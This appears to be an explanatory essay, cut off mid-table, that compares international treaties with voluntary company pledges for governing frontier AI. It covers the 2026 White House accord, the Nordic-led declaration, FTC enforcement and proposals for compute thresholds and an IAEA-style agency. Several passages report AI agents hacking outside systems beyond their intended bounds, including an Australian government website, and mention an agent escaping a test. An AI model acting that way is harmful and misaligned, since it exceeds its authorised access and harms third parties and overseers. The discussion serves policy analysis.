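# International treaties and national voluntary pledges as routes to governing frontier AI

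## Treaties, pledges and how they came to be compared

International treaties and voluntary pledges by companies are two ways of governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. General-purpose models can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI systems usually did one thing, such as recognising faces. In a treaty, states promise one another under international law to take or refrain from certain actions concerning these models. In a voluntary pledge, a company makes a public promise, often to its own government, that no law requires it to make or keep.

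Few companies train frontier models, because doing so takes an enormous number of specialised chips and the money to buy them. Most of these companies are American or Chinese. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the guests at an August 2026 White House meeting on rules for frontier models included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia. xAI, now part of SpaceX, is another American frontier developer, and the Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The American and Chinese governments therefore have direct authority over nearly all of the leading developers, and a pledge by half a dozen firms can cover much of the American frontier.

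### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the governments meant to take on a legal obligation, not on its title. States have called their treaties conventions, protocols, pacts and charters, and some documents with grand titles are not legally binding. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, itself a treaty, sets out the rules for making and ending treaties, and many governments that never joined it still accept its main rules as customary law.

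Diplomats first negotiate the treaty's text, sometimes for two governments and sometimes for nearly two hundred. Large conferences often work by consensus, so a single unwilling state can delay or weaken a draft. States then sign the treaty. For most treaties with many members, signing does not yet bind a state to the terms, but the Vienna Convention obliges a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join.

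Ratification is the domestic approval that a state needs before a signed treaty binds it, and each constitution sets its own procedure. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must vote in favour, so 34 of the 100 can block a treaty. Presidents often avoid that vote by making executive agreements, which bind the country internationally just as a treaty does. A binding agreement on AI would therefore not strictly need the votes of 67 senators, but Congress would still have to pass any new legislation it required.

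Entry into force is the date from which a treaty binds the states that have ratified it. The treaty's text sets the condition, usually a certain number of ratifications. Some treaties also list particular states that must ratify first. Such a list protects the other members from being bound while a rival is not, but it gives each listed state a veto over entry into force. For a frontier AI treaty, the obvious states to list would be the United States and China.

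Most modern treaties also let states withdraw after a period of notice, which is three months in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

If a state breaks a treaty without leaving it, there is no international police force to make it comply. The other members can protest, suspend their own obligations, impose sanctions, or go to an international court if both sides have accepted its authority. Negotiators therefore often try to add verification (ways for parties to check that others are keeping their promises) and enforcement (penalties or other consequences for breaking them), but many treaties are weak on one or both.

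### Promises outside a treaty, and national law

Governments also make political commitments to one another that they do not intend as law. These need no ratification and can take effect on the day leaders agree to them. A government that later drops one goes back on its word but breaks no law. The international summits on AI have produced documents of this kind. The first summit, in the United Kingdom in 2023, ended with the Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. At the next, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders signed the Seoul Declaration, which the UK government presented as a commitment to closer international cooperation. The leaders' text from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 shifted the emphasis to "industry-led voluntary measures".

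A company's pledge, by contrast, requires no commitment from any state. The company decides what to promise and can change the pledge quickly. Only the company checks whether it has kept the pledge, unless it invites outsiders to do so. If it breaks the pledge, it may lose customers, staff or goodwill in government. American consumer-protection law, which punishes companies that deceive customers about their practices, might also apply if the pledge is precise enough.

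National law binds every company within its scope, including those that would never have signed a pledge. It can cover foreign companies that sell into the country, as the EU's AI Act does, but it has much less control over what a laboratory in Beijing trains for Chinese customers. In the United States, federal legislation on frontier AI was still being drafted in June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a single week in which the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI (a president's instruction to federal agencies), OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, and two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, had a bill in draft.

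| | Treaty | Political commitment | Voluntary pledge | National law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | States | Governments | Companies | Nobody; a legislature commands |
| To whom | The other member states | Other governments | The public, often through a government | Does not apply |
| Who checks | Other members or an inspectorate, if the treaty provides for one | Usually nobody | The company, or an auditor it hires | Regulators and courts |
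| What follows a breach | Protest, suspension, sanctions, sometimes a court case | Diplomatic embarrassment | Bad publicity, lost goodwill | Fines, orders, lawsuits |
| How fast it can change | Years, unless the text allows a quicker route for technical rules | Weeks or months | Days | Months or years |

In practice the two routes overlap. A treaty binds states, so it would reach OpenAI or DeepSeek only once each government had put the treaty's obligations into national law or used powers it already had. Anyone who wants a treaty on frontier AI therefore implicitly wants national rules too. Pledges can also become law if a legislature copies them.

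The last row deserves more weight for AI than for most technologies because the most advanced models keep changing, and a limit that negotiators wrote for one year's models could miss the next year's entirely. Treaties can deal with this by putting the technical details in an annex that an expert body may amend, but the members have to agree to that procedure at the outset. A company can quickly update its pledge to deal with a new danger, but it can also delete an inconvenient line just as quickly.

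### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

Six events brought the two routes into open competition.

- July 2023: Seven American companies promised President Biden's White House that they would, among other things, test new models for dangerous capabilities before release and let outside experts take part.
- May 2024: At the time of the Seoul summit, sixteen companies from several countries, one of them Chinese, promised to set out the levels of risk at which they would decline to develop or release a model.
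- 21 September 2026: Leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published, and asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution for the purpose.
- 22 September 2026: President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.
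- 24 September 2026: Trump received President Xi Jinping of China in Washington for a summit at which the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside audits that Trump called "morally binding", as the news agency AP reported.

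The declaration of 21 September had 22 signatories at its launch, but they represented at most 20 countries, not the "more than 20" reported in some accounts, because two are Finnish and one is the Commission president. Which countries did not sign matters more than how many did. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, in Hindustan Times, listed the United States, China, Britain and France among those that had not. The leading developers are therefore headquartered outside the signatory countries, though many of them sell there.

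The two September documents are sets of promises without legal force. The declaration creates no agency or testing regime, and governments would still have to negotiate both. The White House accord imposes no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The larger disagreement is over what each document is meant to lead to.

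Trump made that disagreement explicit in his UN speech, in which he dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and said his country would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". He added that his government would watch AI closely and try to keep its lead safely and responsibly, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report on the debate by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

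Trump had two main reasons for opposing global AI rules. One was the race with China, which he had put more bluntly on social media the day before, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" The other was distrust of the people warning about AI. In the speech he likened their warnings to those about global warming and said that the same people were behind both, as Gulf News reported in *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. That comparison does little to support his case, since climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet. The argument about China is stronger, because a country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival. But a treaty binding both countries would be meant to prevent that, so the argument counts more clearly against unilateral restraint than against a treaty.

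It is unclear how much the phrase "globalist scheme" covers. It plainly includes a UN body with power over American companies, but it may not include a narrow agreement with Beijing. Two days later, Trump was prepared to accept the incident channel with Xi. Such a channel is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what they build. Trump had not ruled out all oversight at home either. He had said earlier that the United States would monitor the technology through the Department of Justice if necessary, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

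The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, took the other side on the same day. He has argued that national measures cannot be enough because AI systems and their risks cross borders, and he asked for a multilateral risk management framework under independent oversight. He also recalled that strategic rivals had learned to manage shared dangers during the Cold War. President Macron of France, which had not signed the declaration, said that governments should be able to audit AI models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". His concern applies directly to national pledges, because people in Nairobi or Helsinki use American models and face the same risks from them, yet their governments have no part in checking the promises that American companies make in Washington.

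### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument over pledges and treaties confuses whether pledges can replace a treaty with whether they are worth having until there is one. A person can consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and the evidence that would settle one does not settle the other.

To replace a treaty, pledges would have to do most of what a good treaty could do. They would have to survive changes of management and of president, and hold even when a competitor gains by cheating. They would also have to cover Chinese developers or work well enough without them, and someone outside the company would have to be able to detect a breach. As a stopgap, pledges need only be better than no promise at all, without making a treaty less likely.

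People who agree on nearly everything else can disagree about that last condition. If the accord persuades legislators and foreign governments that the problem is under control, a stopgap can become a replacement for a treaty without anyone having argued that it should. The accord could also help a treaty's drafters, because companies that have spent two years working with outside auditors will have produced methods, and people trained in them, that the drafters could use.

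The accord of 29 September fits either reading. Its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, which sounds like a first stage, at least towards national law. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that they also committed themselves to the steps whether or not the law ever requires them. Trump and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both signed the accord but may well have understood it differently. A week after his UN speech, Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

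Critics also blur the distinction between saying that pledges cannot replace law and saying that they have no value even for the time being. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told AP that legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers were "the only way" to reduce the risks. Taken literally, this is the second claim, which is much stronger and needs its own evidence.

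The length of the wait also matters. Companies that could be trusted to keep a pledge for six months might not keep it through ten years of competition. If a treaty on frontier AI takes a decade to negotiate and ratify, a stopgap has to serve in its place for all that time, and the second question becomes almost as demanding as the first.

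## The case that company pledges can stand in for a treaty

Among supporters of the White House accord, David Sacks comes closest to the view that pledges make a treaty unnecessary. Sacks had been Trump's "AI czar", his chief official for AI policy. By September 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) described him as the former czar, while other outlets still called him an adviser to the president. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks left safety to the companies and said of public fears, "I think this is becoming a panic."

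After the signing, Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took the post to mean that Sacks considered the job done, though he could also have seen the accord as a stopgap. Two signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, were more cautious, each calling the accord a start.

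Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from what Trump, Sacks and sympathetic analysts have said, it runs roughly like this:

1. An international agreement on frontier AI would take years and might never come. Adam Thierer argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the free-market R Street Institute, that schemes for global control were unworkable and that flexible, informal standards would achieve more.
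2. Few companies build frontier AI, and a president can gather their leaders in one room. "The biggest people in the world signed that," Trump told reporters after the White House lunch.
3. These companies could lose everything if something went badly wrong, so they will be careful and will police one another. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that "safety is how trust is earned".
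4. Companies can revise a pledge as fast as the technology changes. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, makes this case for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, while noting that the accord leaves some questions unanswered.
5. A treaty would bind the countries that obey the law and leave their rivals free. This is the hawkish case against arms control, which Dodge and Hochberg of the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, apply to AI.

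If all five claims are true, pledges will protect the public sooner than a treaty could and burden the United States less. But the claims that diplomacy is slow and that rivals cheat are arguments against a treaty, and someone who wanted no safeguards at all could also make them. Whether pledges can replace a treaty depends on whether the right companies have signed, what they have promised, and what would make them keep their word.

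### What the six companies signed

The accord fits on one page and has 308 words, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary hostile to it. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia.

Nearly two dozen executives came to Trump's lunch, but most left without signing the accord. Those who didn't sign included Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies build their own models and rent computing power to other developers to train theirs.

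Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Four "layers of controls and audits" follow, each run within a single company or by a contractor it hires.

The first layer is internal controls. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) during training and after release, particularly for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical threats. They should also "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In the preceding months, OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, including an Australian government website. The requirement is demanding, because a single incident would violate it. But the text sets no level of danger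 at which a company must stop training a model or keep it from the public. The companies that made the Seoul pledge in 2024 had at least promised to define such levels.

The accord also calls for each company to "empower" an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. It is unclear how much power the team would have, and the accord does not mention a right to delay a release. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People inside OpenAI had noticed the danger but lacked the authority to make executives act on it.

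The external auditor is the most important addition. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, a clause-by-clause legal reading, points out that the signatories did not say who qualifies as independent, what tests the auditor should run or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The company chooses and pays the auditor. That alone does not make the audit unreliable, because American companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances. But those accountants follow common standards, and a supervisory board, which the accord lacks, inspects the larger accounting firms and can punish them.

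The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means as the company intended. An auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed.

The people who trust the companies most do not seem to put much faith in outside auditors. Eastland reported that Sacks has dismissed outside assessments of AI models as "pseudoscience". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reported that Trump told reporters it was very hard for somebody to come in and get into the models because they were so complex. If they are right, the one outside check in the accord will not be worth much, and the accord will depend entirely on the companies' own care.

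The last of the four layers is an independent committee of the board, which should receive the internal and external reviewers' reports and see that the company fixes the problems they find. This could matter a good deal because directors can overrule managers who are in a hurry to release a model, which a safety team usually can't do. However, the accord does not specify what the committee must do when it learns of a serious problem, and independence from managers may make little difference where one manager controls the shareholder vote, as Zuckerberg does at Meta.

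Beyond the four layers, the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) both report that the companies "will" do this. The document uses "should" for the four layers, and Republic World's statement that it "mandates" them is the outlet's own wording. A charitable explanation is that "should" is meant for every frontier developer, including those that did not sign. The promise then depends on the final sentence, where the six signatories bind themselves, at least morally: "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

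The accord says only that writing its terms into law later "may make sense", which commits nobody to support such a law. AI Central sees this line as a way for six rich companies to write rules they already meet and then impose the cost on smaller competitors. It says that every signatory already had all four layers in place, in which case the accord changed almost nothing on the day it took effect. But the companies later agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by a fixed date, which suggests that at least some of them still had work to do.

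### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord set no dates. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name its members or describe its powers. By December the administration had a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on a timetable with them.

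| Deadline | What the companies agreed to | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, when the audit must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How long the timetable may run |
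| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the minimum is, and whether it is the same for all six |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What happens if it does not meet, or finds a breach |

The wording is stronger for some pledges than for others. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies "committed" to having the minimum standards in place but "will aim to" have the board committee meet, so a company whose committee never met could still say it had kept its word.

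The timetable is good evidence for the claim about speed. The companies went from a page without dates to a schedule in 65 days, and treaty negotiators rarely move that fast. At the same meeting, officials and companies also discussed weaknesses in cryptography that AI developers had recently discovered, so the accord seems to have given the government a standing group it can call together when new issues arise. But the hard questions about auditors were as open in December as in September.

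The dates make a breach easier to see. From 1 January 2027, anyone can ask each company which auditor it has hired, although the companies have not promised to answer.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken pledge?

The accord has no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, and The National Law Review concludes that a company faces no legal consequence for ignoring it. Londono disagrees. He argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. If he is right, the pledge is enforceable, and the case that it can stand in for a treaty is much stronger.

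The relevant law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* sets out the test that the FTC has used since 1983. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, which in practice means that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC need not prove that the company intended to deceive. Implied claims and half-truths count, and misleading a significant minority of consumers can be enough.

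This law has worked against broken promises before. In 2014 the messaging service Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had told users their messages would disappear, even though recipients could easily save them. That promise was simple, and anyone could check it.

If a signatory told its customers it had hired an independent auditor when it had not, the FTC would have a good case, because the statement is false and precise, and a business choosing between AI suppliers might well care about it. The case would be harder if the company had hired an auditor, who then found its controls against hacking weak. The company promised "robust" controls, and nobody has defined the word. Its lawyers would say that "robust" is a matter of opinion, that "should" expresses an aim, and that no reasonable customer took one page signed at a White House lunch as a guarantee. The FTC would have to prove what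 customers understood the promise to mean before it could prove that the company broke it.

The December deadlines help because they are more precise, but they appeared in a White House statement about what the companies had agreed to. To use them, the FTC would need to show that a company itself had made the promise to consumers, for example by repeating it on its website or in its sales material.

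Even a successful case would leave gaps. For a first violation of Section 5, the FTC can usually obtain an order to stop, and it can seek large fines only if the company later breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order. The law protects customers who were misled, but it does little for a stranger whose systems an AI agent has broken into, because nobody made that stranger a promise. A company can also generally avoid the charge by announcing, before it changes its conduct, that it is dropping the pledge. Consumer law therefore cannot hold companies to their pledges for as long as a treaty substitute would need to last.

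It is uncertain whether the FTC would act. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review earlier investigations and orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the FTC has since pulled back from cases about what AI products can do but still brings cases against companies that make false claims about them. A case over a broken pledge would be of the second kind. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. Yet on 30 September, the day after the signing, the FTC disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they had contained their agents and what they had disclosed, according to AI Central. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is also a vice chair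 of the Super Intelligence Force, so he is well placed to notice a breach, though he might be reluctant to sue over an accord that his own president signed.

So Londono's claim holds for a few exact promises that a company has made in its own name. The FTC probably can't enforce the vaguer parts of the accord, which include nearly everything about how safe the models must be.

### Fear of ruin and mutual policing

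With little legal enforcement, pledges depend mainly on the companies' own interests, and the companies have a great deal to lose. In its prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI already faces a class action over one of its agents' break-ins. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Fear of disaster can therefore change a company's plans, although in this case it delayed a share sale rather than a model.

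But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and the damage from a frontier model could be far greater than that. People outside the company would bear the rest. A developer that thinks only of its own survival will therefore take more risk than the public would want, even if it is rational. Competition encourages further risk-taking, because the reward for being first comes quickly and goes to one company, while an accident may never happen.

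The idea that companies will police one another goes well beyond the accord. Trump's word was "self-policing". The accord does not let Google read Anthropic's audits or oblige Meta to report what it learns about xAI. Rivals do have a commercial motive to expose each other's failures, and they employ some of the few people able to recognise them. So far this has had little effect, and the public learned of the ignored warnings at OpenAI from a newspaper that had seen company emails, not from a rival.

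Competition law is also an obstacle. Companies may usually share safety methods, but competitors who agree to slow down or hold back products risk an antitrust case. AI companies have asked the federal government for exemptions to agree on limits to development, but Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Ferguson doubts their sincerity because they are also asking for more safety regulation. Congress or the antitrust authorities would probably have to give permission before companies could police each other by setting a limit and punishing whoever crosses it. Needing that permission would take away some of the speed that makes pledges attractive.

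### The hawkish case against AI arms control

Hawks think a treaty would restrain only the United States, which is a more serious objection than that it would be slow. An American government that accepted limits on training would have journalists, courts, Congress and its own companies' employees watching it, and would find it hard to cheat for long. The Chinese government faces much less scrutiny at home, so it could sign the same treaty, secretly exceed the limits and gain an advantage.

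The argument is older than AI. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states that distrust each other enough to need arms control are, for the same reason, unlikely to agree on any that matters. Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official under President Reagan, argued in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", that catching a violator achieves nothing unless the other side is willing to respond, and that democracies will often prefer to doubt the evidence. Hawks often cite the Soviet Union, which ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons.

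AI looks harder to control than missiles in at least one respect. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running a shopping site from above. The rewards for cheating might also be greater. When two countries each have thousands of warheads, a few dozen hidden ones change little. But if a lead of several months in AI could decide a conflict, as some hawks believe, even a small violation might be disastrous. The main dispute is over how much a rival could gain before anyone noticed.

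The argument also counts against strict pledges. The accord restrains only the companies that choose to keep it, all of which are American. If one-sided restraint is dangerous, a strict pledge is as dangerous as a treaty that China breaks, and arguably more so, because under a treaty China would at least have to hide what it was doing.

Supporters of pledges reply that the accord's audits and board committees do not limit how fast anyone builds, so the United States would lose little or none of its lead. They add that if China pulled ahead, American companies could loosen their pledges at once, whereas a government would have to give notice before leaving a treaty. Both replies are sound, but they rely on pledges being undemanding and easy to drop. To be trusted in place of a treaty, pledges would have to be firm, above all when a competitor is gaining, and it is hard to see how the same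 pledge could be both firm and easy to drop.

### What evidence could settle

Much of this can be tested. Past negotiations can show how long treaties take and how often they fail, although they cannot prove that a particular treaty will never come. What companies did after their promises of 2023 and 2024, and what other industries did under similar pressure, is evidence of whether self-interest leads companies to keep a pledge when they would gain by breaking it. Successive versions of safety policies can show whether companies, being free to revise their promises, have tightened or relaxed them. Claims about cheating can be checked against the history of arms control, which includes cases of violation, detection and response by the other side.

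People who agree on every fact above could still disagree about how much risk of an accident a country should accept to lower its risk of falling behind China. For some of them, that judgment decides whether they would accept company pledges in place of a treaty.

The claim that the signatories will police each other will face an early test. If one of them has no auditor on 1 January 2027, the other five will have to either say so publicly or keep quiet.

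## The case for a binding international agreement

Much of the case for a treaty is that a frontier model can do harm almost anywhere, but the government best placed to control it is that of the country where its developer works. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website. Australian prosecutors could in principle investigate the break-in afterwards, but no Australian official had authority over how an American company trained those agents, tested them or connected them to the internet. Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, made the argument for a international response when explaining why he had backed the declaration of 21 September. Because the risks cross borders, he wrote, "effective safeguards will require international cooperation", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

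A government without frontier developers can, on its own, strengthen its computer systems and keep dangerous products off its market. But market rules won't stop an agent that escapes from a test in California, or a pathogen that someone made with a model's help in a third country. Singapore and Australia depend on rules written in Washington and Beijing for protection against those threats.

That is a good reason for Singapore to want a treaty, but a weaker one for the United States, because Congress could regulate most of the leading developers on its own. Congress can't slow down Chinese developers, however. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, the United States could lose its lead by pausing for a year. China's leaders have a similar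 problem, since any restraint on their side would widen the gap. Both governments might prefer that both slow down, yet each may still press on, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Restraint has to be mutual, so that neither the United States nor China falls behind by holding back. Someone has to verify compliance, because a government that expects its rival to cheat has a strong reason to cheat first. Abandoning the agreement must also have serious consequences, or it will last only until one side thinks it can win. The White House accord meets none of these conditions for China, which is not part of it.

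The companies' leaders describe their own position in much the same way. Finke notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would favour a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for development to slow, The Straits Times reported. Companies risk little by asking for a slowdown they don't expect to happen, but these calls are still some evidence that the pressure to race is real.

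A practical argument for an agreement is that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals. A government that wanted to know who had the chips would need help from the other countries in the chain.

### What the leaders asked for in September 2026

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched the declaration of 21 September. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland is short, and it contains three requests:

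1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
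3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The published list of names on the declaration has 22 entries, from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (which has two), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. News outlets have given the number of countries as 20, 21 or 22. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 plus the Commission, probably by counting Finland twice. The figure of 22 counts every name as a country. The leaders left the declaration open, so the total may have grown since.

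The main absentees were the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, according to Stanciuc. Their reasons differed. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to work together more closely on AI, including its international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

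The requests are weaker than the headlines suggested. The leaders appealed to companies for "mandatory" testing, but a company can make testing compulsory only for its own staff. Only governments can make it compulsory for every company, and the leaders didn't say whether they meant national laws or a treaty. An institution that "enables" verification might only supply methods and training while governments do the inspecting. The institution could call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but the leaders did not ask for it to have the power to stop anyone, and they left the thresholds undefined, as Hindustan Times noted.

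Seven weeks later, some of them went further in Paris. President Macron, who had not signed in September, joined the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in a second declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository for results that are safe to publish, and "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. Governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

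The US Treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The Paris document made more precise promises but started with fewer governments behind it, and only five of the 20 countries from September were among its first signatories. The Paris meeting was much smaller, so this doesn't show that the others refused.

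### An atomic energy agency for AI

Støre compared the institution he had in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), A News reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he too would prefer a body like the IAEA inside the UN, but that the question should stay open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it carried the UN's name. Støre said he would be encouraged to see the G7 and the British G20 presidency take up the work, the Greek news site enikos.gr reported in *AI*.

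The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks whether countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are diverting uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories. Each country declares what it holds, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. The agency can't punish a violator, but its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of the five permanent members vetoes them. An equivalent agency for AI would send inspectors to count advanced chips and visit data centres.

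The IAEA is an awkward model for AI because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. If negotiators copied that arrangement, inspectors would have full access in Norway and Kenya, which have no significant frontier developers, and very little in the United States and China. Those two countries also have vetoes in the UN Security Council. An equivalent agency for AI would have to inspect its most powerful members first, which the IAEA never did.

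Finke suggests that many governments accepted nuclear inspections they might otherwise have thought intrusive because they believed the danger was real. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke assumes that governments negotiating an AI treaty would be about as worried, and cites a public statement by AI researchers and executives that compared the risk from AI with nuclear war. But Trump's government, not the researchers and executives, would have to ratify the treaty, and Trump distrusts the people who warn about AI.

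Supporters of an agency disagree about whether it should be able to halt development. The September declaration does not call for a slowdown or a pause. Støre went a little further, saying in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people stay in control of them. António Guterres has called "runaway artificial intelligence" one of three existential threats, together with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, and has warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety". But he endorsed the same modest institution the leaders had proposed, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

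Researchers who have worked out what a treaty might contain would go much further. In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which inspectors could pause a dangerous project. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues to halt progress towards AI much more capable than humans. MIRI, a Californian group, thinks such AI would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. In a July 2026 paper, Finke assumes a limit like MIRI's is in place and examines when it should end.

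### Limits on computing power

All three designs use training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and compute comes from specialised chips that only a few firms can make. Inspectors can therefore count chips much more easily than they can judge what a model can do.

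The hard part is choosing a numerical threshold. Scholefield and colleagues collected the thresholds in laws and in proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil; Tolga Bilge; Robert Trager and colleagues; and the campaign group PauseAI.

| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
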